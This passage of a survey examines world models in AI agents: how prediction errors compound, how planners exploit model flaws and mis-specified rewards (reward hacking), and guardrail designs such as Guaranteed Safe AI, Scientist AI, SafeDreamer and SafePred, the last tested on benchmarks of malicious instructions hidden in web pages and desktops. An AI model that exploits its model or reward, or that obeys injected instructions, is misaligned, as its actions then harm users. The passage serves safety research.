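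Six and colleagues traced most of their failures in block stacking to a single rule for what happens when the gripper reaches the end of the row. Readable code made the mistake easy to find, but the agent still needed the right experience to fix it. The demonstrations weren't enough to determine the correct rule, and further episodes didn't reliably correct the mistake.

An inspector learns less from a program that contains only a policy, because the program specifies what the agent will do but not what the agent expects to happen. In one of Codex's StarCraft programs, some units retreat when certain enemies come within 2.8 map units. The rule is easy to follow, but the code doesn't show why that distance was chosen. Another program has a rule that applies only to one particular marine on the fourth step of the battle.

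Such specific rules can fail when conditions change. One DoorKey program's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when its view shrank from 7 × 7 squares to 5 × 5. Codex restored it to 100% with one revision, without running the environment. But when the marines in the eight-against-nine battle had a shorter sight range, the win rate fell from 85% to 4%, and a revision lowered it to 2%.

Many environments have no code to read, and even a server's code doesn't cover how its users will behave. Programs based on written descriptions usually lack exact speeds, distances and forces, as Alaswad and colleagues point out. A robot would also need a neural network to turn camera images into the objects these programs refer to, and an inspector couldn't read that network.

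Zhang and colleagues suggest applying their method to digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real systems. They acknowledge that a policy written for such a simulation may be unreliable wherever the simulation differs from the real system.

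## What goes wrong when the world model is inaccurate

A learned world model differs from the real system, and its developers usually don't know in advance where. Even small errors can matter, because an agent chains many predictions together and its search favours actions that the model overrates.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a world model predicts each of a server's responses correctly 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets 50 responses in a row right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Real errors usually aren't independent, because once the model wrongly predicts that a command worked, its next predictions build on that mistake. But many errors are harmless, such as a wrong process number. An accuracy of 98% would be very high for a world model of software. Qwen-AgentWorld's fidelity score is 58.7 out of 100, although that score isn't directly comparable with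 the percentage of correct predictions.

The simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort a predicted return. It compares one policy's return in the real environment with its return in the model. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them perfectly. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. In the usual form, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to work by Kearns and Singh,

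error in the return ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. The bound grows with the square of this horizon, because a longer task has more steps at which the model can go wrong and more reward to mispredict after each mistake. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in predicted rewards do less damage, since their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon.

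The usual proof overestimates the damage, because it lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, which for δ = 0.02 and 50 steps is the same 36%. Their bound is

error in the return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

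No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because they constructed an environment and a model whose error equals it. For δ = 0.02, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 49 | 24.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 66.4 |

An agent that picks the best policy according to the model can lose up to twice this amount, because the model may underestimate the value of the truly best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

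Replanning after every action keeps prediction errors from accumulating beyond a single plan, but it can't recover information that the agent has lost. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot whose latent state no longer includes an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, and by the time the obstacle appears, the robot may be unable to stop.

### Why planning makes errors worse

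The simulation lemma holds for any policy, regardless of how the agent got it. A planner chooses actions by their predicted results, so it is more likely to pick the ones the model overrates. In the server example, somebody later needs a deleted backup with probability 0.3. If the model estimates this probability as 0.03, deletion looks worth 1 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.85, compared with 0.8 for clearing the cache. The agent therefore deletes the backup, which is really worth −0.5. An equally large error in the other direction, an estimate of 0.57, would have done no harm because the agent would have correctly cleared the cache.

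The more options a planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the value of the one it picks. Suppose every option is really worth 0.5 and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.81 among ten options and about 1.15 among 1,000. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Here the only harm is that the chosen option turns out worse than predicted, because all the options are equally good. The curse leads to bad decisions when the model's errors are largest for bad actions, which is likely if its data came from competent people who rarely took such actions.

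Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in world models released by other researchers. They ran each planner as usual but executed its current plan after every round of search. In the Wall task, the agent has to go through a door into another room. Plans from the cross-entropy method (CEM) worked in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Over the first 30 rounds, the model predicted that the plans were getting steadily better.

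The table shows some of their results, including some for MPPI, another planner that samples many action sequences. A problem counts as lost if an earlier plan solved it but the final plan failed.

| World model | Task | Planner | Problems solved in some round | Share lost by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% |
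| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 8% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% |

Of the 13 combinations tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. The model's own predictions were almost no help in identifying failing plans. On the Wall task, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks. Some failing plans used only ordinary actions, but the model mispredicted the result of the sequence.

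On Wall, the failing plans exploited a fault in the training data, where the recorded positions disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions reached 82% success. Tian and colleagues also found a repair that doesn't require retraining the world model. A small network estimates which movements would have produced the predicted states, and the planner avoids plans whose movements don't match those estimates. This raised success on Wall to 76%. On a cube-moving task, it raised success from 70% to 81%, even though the agent was already replanning as it went.

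Other researchers have looked for planners exploiting model errors and found little of it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when an agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that a short planning horizon and constant replanning explain this. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return was too high by about 2. The overestimate was barely larger for a planner that followed the model's gradients than for one that sampled actions, although following gradients might be expected to find errors more efficiently. How much a planner exploits its model therefore depends heavily on the model, the task and the search method.

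### Why some exploitation is nearly unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed preference between two policies. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π, and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

On the server, clearing the cache has a true value of 0.8 and deleting the backup has a true value of −0.5. The faulty model predicts 0.8 and 0.85, which reverses the preference and makes the model exploitable.

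The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all those sufficiently close to it, such as the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, a model can be exploited unless it ranks the policies in exactly the same order as their real returns, or all policies have the same return in reality, or all have the same return in the model.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises J and lowers Ĵ, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the set, the gradients of J and Ĵ always point in the same direction, and the paper shows that the two rankings must be identical.

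An inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly. If the server model put the risk at 0.1, the predicted value of deletion would be 0.5, which is too high but still below the 0.8 for clearing the cache. Ranking policies correctly is harder when the agent has several decisions to make. Suppose it must also decide whether to install a security update, and the model correctly predicts that skipping the update lowers a policy's value by 0.5. Deleting the backup instead of clearing the cache actually lowers the value by 1.3, but the model predicts a drop of only 0.3. The model therefore wrongly ranks deleting the backup and installing the update above clearing the cache and skipping the update.

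A planner with this model would still choose correctly, because clearing the cache and installing the update is the best policy both in the model and in reality. The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, not how often a planner will choose the worse policy or how much it will lose. It also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies, but their true returns can differ only slightly. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and an agent that sees the whole state.

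The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which two reward functions, rather than two models, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that a wrong reward could produce any reversal that a wrong model produces, but the converse is false. For example, if the reward depends only on which command the agent runs, a mistake about the command's results cannot change the ranking, but rewarding the wrong command can reverse it.

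Imperfect reward functions and imperfect world models also differ when there is only a finite list of policies to choose from. Under mild conditions, some imperfect reward function ranks the policies differently from the true reward function without reversing any pair. The paper shows that world models have no such guarantee. However, every possible model in its counterexample ranks the three policies correctly, so the lack of a guarantee does no harm there.

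### The safe horizon

The paper also derives a condition that rules out large reversals. It counts a reversal only if the two policies' returns differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible if the effective horizon is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For δ = 0.02 and ε = 1, this safe horizon is about 8 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate would extend it to about 72. A simpler and stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), so planning twice as far ahead requires a model four times as accurate.

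The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound and is exact for the worst case, but it gives little information about typical cases. The paper compares it with the actual reversals in a three-state environment where the highest possible return is 10. A model with a worst-case error of δ = 0.81 caused reversals of up to 0.66, far below the formula's limit of 8.79. A model with a smaller error, δ = 0.64, caused larger reversals of up to 4.35, against a limit of 8.52.

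Measuring δ is also difficult because it is the largest error over every state and action, including those nobody has tried. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded data, which ordinary training reduces. The difference between reducing this average and making good decisions is called objective mismatch. Suppose a log contains 990 cache clearings and 10 deletions. Model A predicts the clearings perfectly but is off by 0.27 for deletions. Its average error is 0.0027, but an agent using it deletes the backup. Model B is off by 0.05 for everything, so its average error is about 18 times as large, yet its agent correctly clears the cache.

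*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error. This version adds a term for the difference between the agent's policy and the policy that collected the data, and fitting that data more accurately doesn't reduce this term. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, since the bound is already tight, improvements must come from a different training objective, and proposes one based on the worst case.

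### Short rollouts

Developers can limit the accumulation of model errors by keeping imagined rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that starts each rollout from a real recorded state and continues it for only a few steps. The agent can still learn long tasks, because the recorded states come from every stage of the task and a value function estimates the future reward after the rollout ends.

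On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a model-free method, did after 3 million. On another robot, Hopper, giving SAC about as many updates per step as MBPO, but no imagined data, sped up its learning only slightly, so the world model was responsible for most of the gain there. Single-step rollouts on Hopper kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues also found that the model's predicted returns tended to be too low, whereas a policy exploiting the model's errors would make them too high.

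Short rollouts can make training fail even when the model is perfect. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied offline training, where the agent learns only from recorded data. When they replaced the learned model with the environment's true rules, existing methods failed on most tasks.

Suppose rollouts last one step and the server's log has no states in which the backup is missing. An imagined rollout can then reach such a state only at its end. Training uses the estimated value of that state to evaluate deleting the backup, but no rollout continues from there, so nothing corrects the estimate. If it is too high, the agent learns to delete the backup. In Sims and colleagues' experiments, value estimates exploded even though the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. An agent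 that still collects real experience should be less vulnerable, since it can visit the states missing from its log and learn what follows.

### Ensembles and penalties

An agent can also plan with several models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes PETS, a method that uses five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same data. Each network predicts a range of outcomes to account for chance, and differences between the networks' predictions indicate a lack of data. Suppose five server models estimate the risk of deletion at 0.03, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The average value of deletion across the five models is −0.13, so the agent clears the cache. If it had used only the first model, it would have wrongly chosen deletion.

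On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as SAC and 1/125 as much as PPO. Ensembles of networks that predicted a range of outcomes generally did best, and a single network that predicted one outcome did worst. The main drawbacks are that PETS has to train five networks and relies on their disagreement as a warning. If the logs came only from careful administrators, all five networks would underestimate the risk and agree with each other, so there would be no warning.

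MOPO, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, makes the agent pay for uncertainty during offline training. It replaces the reward r with

r − λu

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model can't exceed its true return. On the server, the error in the risk is 0.27 and a missing backup costs 5. A penalty of 5 × 0.27 = 1.35 lowers the apparent value of deletion from 0.85 to −0.5, which is correct. If the model is certain about the cache, any penalty above 0.05 is enough to change the decision.

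The true error is unknown in practice, so Yu and colleagues estimated it from the largest spread of outcomes predicted by any network in an ensemble. This estimate carries no guarantee, and they left λ for developers to choose. The table shows scores on four of their 12 datasets, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. BRAC-v is a model-free method that keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour.

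| Recorded data | Imitation | SAC | BRAC-v | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 11.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 35.8 | 1.8 | 45.3 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
| Walker, medium | 6.6 | 0.9 | 81.3 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 111.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

MOPO scored higher than MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the other, Hopper with expert data, plain imitation scored far higher than either. The penalty still let the agent go beyond what it had seen. When the half-cheetah task changed from running to jumping, MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best attempt in the recorded data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a similar penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

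The reason the penalty works is less clear. MOPO was among the methods that failed in Sims and colleagues' test, where the model was perfect and the penalty was therefore zero. They argue that such penalties had mainly been lowering inflated value estimates at the ends of rollouts, and that model errors were a smaller problem than researchers had assumed.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the penalty and the short limit on rollout length. Their rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps and stopped when the networks in an ensemble disagreed too much. Long rollouts rely less on the value estimate at the end. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but 0.13 after 200. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious ones, and it achieved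 the best results yet on seven.

Their agent can also investigate what it doesn't know. Suppose one option pays off half the time and the data contain no examples of another. An agent with a large enough penalty always takes the familiar option, while theirs tries the unfamiliar one and switches if it is better. This works well when mistakes do little harm, but deleting a backup even once to see what happens could do serious damage.

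### Fresh data

If an agent can still act in the real environment, developers can keep retraining its model on the results. This partly corrects exploitation, because the planner leads the agent to try the actions that the model overrates, and the results show how they actually turn out. Suppose the server agent estimates the risk of deletion from 100 past deletions, of which three caused trouble, and prefers deletion while the estimate is below 4%. Two more bad deletions would normally raise the estimate above 4%. If the true risk is 30%, that takes about seven deletions on average, and by then two people have needed backups that no longer exist. If their complaints take a month to arrive, the agent may delete many more backups before then.

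In Lin and colleagues' experiments on predicting research results, the predictor also needed regular updates, and its accuracy fell below chance without them. *RENEW* (2026), which calls exploitation the "central vulnerability" of model-based reinforcement learning, proposes using people's preferences to repair the model. This could be useful where real mistakes would be too damaging, if the people giving the preferences can recognise a false prediction.

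### Whether model-free training avoids the problem

A model-free agent that trains in the real environment has no world model to exploit, because its actions have real results. But many software agents train in a sandbox, which can also differ from reality. For example, a sandbox has no users who would be affected by a missing backup.

Model-free methods can also exploit errors in a learned value function. When trained offline, they tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data and have no new experience to correct them. In Yu and colleagues' tests, SAC scored between −4.3 and 3.5 on the nine datasets that didn't come from random behaviour. MBPO, which uses SAC with a learned model, scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets, so here an imperfect model was usually better than none. GRPO avoids value-function errors because it has no value function.

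Both approaches can exploit the reward, and a perfect world model doesn't prevent this. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners whose reward came from a network trained on preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task. With the correct reward, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem. One reward network was 88% accurate on test data, but its ranking of the planner's proposals had a correlation of 0.07 with the true ranking.

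Even without tampering with the source of its reward, a model-based agent can exploit errors in both its model and its reward. Errors in the model are easier to correct because observations can contradict them. For example, if the model predicts that nobody will need a backup, the logs may eventually show that somebody did. But no observation can contradict a reward that doesn't account for the backup, so somebody has to notice that the reward fails to describe what people want.

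## Whether a separate world model makes behaviour more predictable

Observations can contradict a false prediction, so people have a way to find errors in a world model. Some researchers expect a separate world model to do more than this and let people predict what the agent will do. An engineer could look up a server agent's estimate of the risk of deleting the backup, read its objective and work out which command it will run. A policy trained only by reward has no separate estimate to look up, even if its choices imply one. The argument has four premises:

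1. An agent's behaviour follows from its world model, its objective and its planner.
2. People can examine each of these separately.
3. They can therefore check a plan before the agent carries it out.
4. Constraints built into the planner will still hold in new situations.

### Three versions of the argument

LeCun calls his version objective-driven AI. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. In his 2022 position paper, one part of that cost is fixed, so training can't change it. He has since proposed using such fixed terms as guardrails. For the server, one term could assign a very large cost to any predicted future without a backup.

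Researchers have tested the search more than the guardrails. *V-JEPA 2* used search to control a robot arm, but its planner minimised only the distance to a photograph of the goal. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May showed that current models are brittle. His company, AMI Labs, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

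*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components that would together provide a guarantee, which is stronger than having a planner try to keep a penalty low. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself can remain a neural network that people can't interpret, because the proof is about the effects of its outputs.

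"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind could provide. A learned black-box simulator, which describes Dreamer's world model, is at level 1 of 5. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics are at level 4. Programs written by language models, like those of WorldCoder, could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

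The guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that it shows to be safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

To be 99% sure that a 50-step prediction is correct at every step, the error rate per step, ε, must be about 0.0002, or one error in 5,000 steps. Because of model exploitation, ε must be this low for the actions the agent chooses, not just for recorded ones.

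People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what each person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. In the server example, somebody might need the backup, so the verifier would reject deletion however small the risk. This would make the agent very predictable, but it could rule out most useful actions, since almost any change to a server might harm some user.

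Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every way harm could occur. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

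Their paper is a research agenda. Its examples of adequate hand-built models include controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where engineers know or control the surroundings. The verifier may have become easier to build since then, given how many new proofs AI systems wrote in 2026. But better proofs don't provide an accurate model of a server's users or a definition of harm.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system without a planner, which they call Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, ways to affect the world and goals of its own to be dangerous in the way they fear. Their design keeps the intelligence, strictly limits the system's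 ways to affect the world and aims to eliminate goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe this as separating understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds.

The system's central part, the Predictor, could act as a guardrail for other agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other software allows the action only if these estimates meet preset safety limits.

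Unlike in reward training, the Predictor's developers would not reward an answer for what happened after somebody acted on it, so training wouldn't favour answers that steer people towards some outcome. The training data would also separate what people wrote from what is true. For example, an entry in a server log might be rewritten as "an administrator wrote that nobody uses this backup", and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that the administrator was right.

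Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build this system. LawZero's paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal safety argument that such a system can predict agents without being an agent itself. LawZero says that the argument depends on assumptions and addresses only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

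The Predictor is unfinished. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported in September that LawZero had received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

A Predictor with no goals could still make serious mistakes. If it estimated the risk of deleting the backup at 0.03 when the true risk was 0.3, a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers.

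### Behaviour that doesn't come from the model

Many model-based agents don't choose their actions purely by planning. Dreamer's policy, for example, chooses actions without using the world model to predict their results. If engineers corrected a world model of a server that underestimated the risk of deletion, a planner would immediately switch to clearing the cache, but they would have to retrain Dreamer's policy. They could test the policy by running it inside the corrected model, but they could also do this with a policy that had never used a world model.

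MuZero searches before each move, but its policy network guides the search. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined the learned model's role in this search by training 20 to 30 agents in each of three environments: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. The researchers then removed the policy's guidance and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the learned model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search using the true rules.

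The learned model was most accurate for the actions the agent usually took. He and colleagues compared predicted and actual rewards for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating policies the same agents learned later. Guiding the search with the policy therefore helped partly because it kept the search to sequences the model predicted more accurately.

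MuZero's moves are hard to predict from its model and objective alone, because its policy network influences which futures the search considers. People can also learn only so much by using a world model to predict what would happen if the agent behaved differently. For example, if engineers banned a server agent's most-used command, they would want to know what the agent would do instead, but the model may be least accurate for those alternatives.

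The experiment covered only small environments without randomness, and He and colleagues suggest that other training losses might produce models that generalise better. MuZero's model also seems much more reliable in Go, where searches far longer than those in training kept improving its play.

### Facts that the model leaves out

Even if an agent always plans with its model, the model may not contain the fact that an inspector wants to check. MuZero's loss, for example, has no target for the next state itself. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses this kind of training using the idea of value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to reality, for a given set of policies and value functions v, if for all of them

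average of [reward + γ × v(next state)] is the same in the model as in reality

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models meet this condition as the sets of policies and value functions grow, until only the true dynamics remain. When the sets are small, a much simpler model is enough. This saves capacity, but the detail it leaves out may matter for safety.

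Suppose deleting the backup leads to a loss of 5 with probability 0.3, which is a loss of 1.5 on average. A model that predicts a guaranteed loss of 1.5 leads to the same choice. But if engineers add a rule against any action with more than a 10% chance of losing a needed backup, they can't apply it using this model, because the model doesn't include that probability.

MuZero may not even achieve value equivalence in practice. Jinke He and colleagues found that its errors grew as it predicted more steps ahead, even for the agent's own behaviour.

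According to Wang and colleagues, other kinds of world model have different gaps. A latent state like Dreamer's may compress information about hazards or make it hard to audit. Models that represent objects and their positions make distances explicit but can miss rare or hidden objects.

An objective can be hard to examine too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. People would have to define harm to state this rule precisely, and to check it they would need a detailed model of the facts that determine whether advice causes harm.

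### Near ties and changing plans

Suppose engineers can read the server agent's model and objective completely. If p is the estimated probability that somebody will need the backup, deleting it is worth 1 − 5p, and clearing the cache is worth 0.8. The agent's choice therefore changes at p = 0.04:

| Estimated probability that somebody needs the backup | Value of deleting it | Value of clearing the cache | Agent's choice |
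| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.8 | Clear the cache |
| 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.8 | Delete the backup |

To predict the agent's choice near this point, the engineers need to know its estimate to within about 0.01. If the true probability were 0.04 and the model had learned it from 100 past deletions, the standard error would be about 0.02, so two agents with the same design could easily make opposite choices because they had learned from different logs.

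Knowing the model's estimate exactly may still not be enough to predict the agent's choice if the planner samples its imagined rollouts. Suppose the model puts p at 0.03, and the planner estimates the value of deletion from 1,000 rollouts and compares it with a fixed 0.8 for clearing the cache. Sampling error would make clearing the cache look better about 3% of the time. Near ties like this limit how well people can predict an agent by reading its model, though they also occur in model-free policies.

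A constraint can remove the tie. If plans must preserve the backup, the planner rejects deletion whether p is 0.03 or 0.05. A limit on the probability of harm helps less, because a small change in the estimate near that limit can still reverse the decision.

The simplest constraint, a ban on the delete command, doesn't need a world model. A world model is useful for constraints on outcomes, which also cover commands nobody thought to ban. For example, the agent might move the backup to a disk that it later erases. A ban on deleting the folder wouldn't prevent this, but a planner with an accurate model would predict that the backup would be gone.

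If an agent replans, approval of its original plan doesn't cover the new plans. People would have to check each new plan, or prove in advance that the planner never selects an unsafe action.

### Avoiding costs with SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, put constraints on a Dreamer agent. They had its world model predict a cost as well as a reward, where the cost counts events such as hitting an obstacle. The agent then looks for behaviour that maximises

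return − λ × (expected cost − b)

where b is the cost limit. The weight λ rises when the agent exceeds the limit, so that avoiding costs becomes more important.

The method has versions with and without planning. The basic planning version uses the cross-entropy method, with six rounds of 500 imagined sequences of 15 steps. Each round picks the sequences with the highest predicted returns among those with predicted costs below the limit. If too few sequences meet the limit, it picks those with the lowest predicted costs instead. The version without planning uses λ to train a policy on imagined rollouts, as Dreamer does.

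On five simulated navigation tasks with camera images, the version without planning earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based agent with a cost limit, and its costs were 94.3% lower. Huang and colleagues also compared it with DreamerV3 on two driving tasks:

| Task | Agent | Average reward | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
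| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

SafeDreamer almost eliminated the costs but earned about a fifth less reward than DreamerV3 in FormulaOne. DreamerV3 has no objective to avoid costs, so the table shows the effect of adding one, not the benefit of having a world model. The comparison with model-free agents that had cost limits is more relevant. In two navigation tasks without images, those agents reduced their costs but had trouble earning high rewards, while SafeDreamer did better on both measures.

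The results in the table come from the version without planning, which learned to avoid costs during training and did not check plans before acting. The planning version earned more reward on a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict the obstacles' movements while acting.

Another agent planned with the true simulator and still struggled to stay safe on that task. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon and lack of any estimate of later harm. So even with a perfect world model, checking a plan can miss harm that occurs after the plan ends.

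Model errors also made a strict cost limit impractical for the planning version. The model could predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe situation, so a limit of zero might have rejected every plan. Huang and colleagues therefore set the limit at 2.0 in the tasks with images. When they removed the loss for reconstructing observations in one task, the agent's costs did not fall. This supports the concern that a model can lose safety-relevant facts when its training doesn't require it to preserve them.

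These experiments don't show that constraints hold in new situations. People defined the costs in advance, and Huang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task. In a further driving test, they trained and tested the agent on the same road but varied the vehicles' positions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that rare, safety-critical failures may never appear in a training set. A learned cost model would then have no examples of them.

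### Checking a language agent's actions with SafePred

People can use a world model to check an agent's actions even if the agent doesn't plan with one. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for language-model agents that operate computers. In one example, an agent gets a project to run by changing the system's version of Python, but this may break other programs that depend on the old version.

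Before each action, SafePred prompts another language model to predict in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task. The same model compares these predictions with written safety policies. If the risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revised guidance, and must propose another action. SafePred doesn't simulate a long sequence of screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such rollouts unreliable.

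The tests used an agent based on GPT-4o, and the guardrail used Qwen3-Max to make its predictions. OS-Harm tests agents on desktop tasks that include hidden malicious instructions and opportunities for the agent to cause harm through its own mistakes. WASP tests whether malicious instructions on websites can mislead an agent. HarmonyGuard, another guardrail, also used Qwen3-Max but judged actions only from the current situation.

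| Guardrail | OS-Harm, complied with policies | OS-Harm, completed task | WASP, complied with policies | WASP, completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is encouraging because a guardrail can easily make an agent safe by stopping it from doing anything useful. But SafePred's compliance advantage over HarmonyGuard is small in absolute terms. The percentages imply 100 OS-Harm tasks and 84 WASP tasks, so SafePred's agent complied in six more tasks on one benchmark and four more on the other. A language model judged compliance, which adds some uncertainty.

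Much of SafePred's advantage may come from the guidance it gives the agent after rejecting an action, rather than from prediction. Chen and colleagues also had guardrails label individual actions from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so they recognised unsafe actions about equally well.

The evidence on delayed harm is weaker still. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. Without a guardrail, the agent complied in 41 of them (93.2%). SafePred and general safety instructions each raised this to all 44, but with the general instructions the agent completed only 2.3% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and don't properly test for harm that builds up over many steps.

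Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, to make the predictions. With this model, the agent complied in 94.0% of OS-Harm tasks, slightly less than with general safety instructions, even though the model's training examples came from OS-Harm. SafePred with Qwen3-Max took almost three times as long per task as the unguarded agent. They also found that vague safety policies led to wrong risk assessments.

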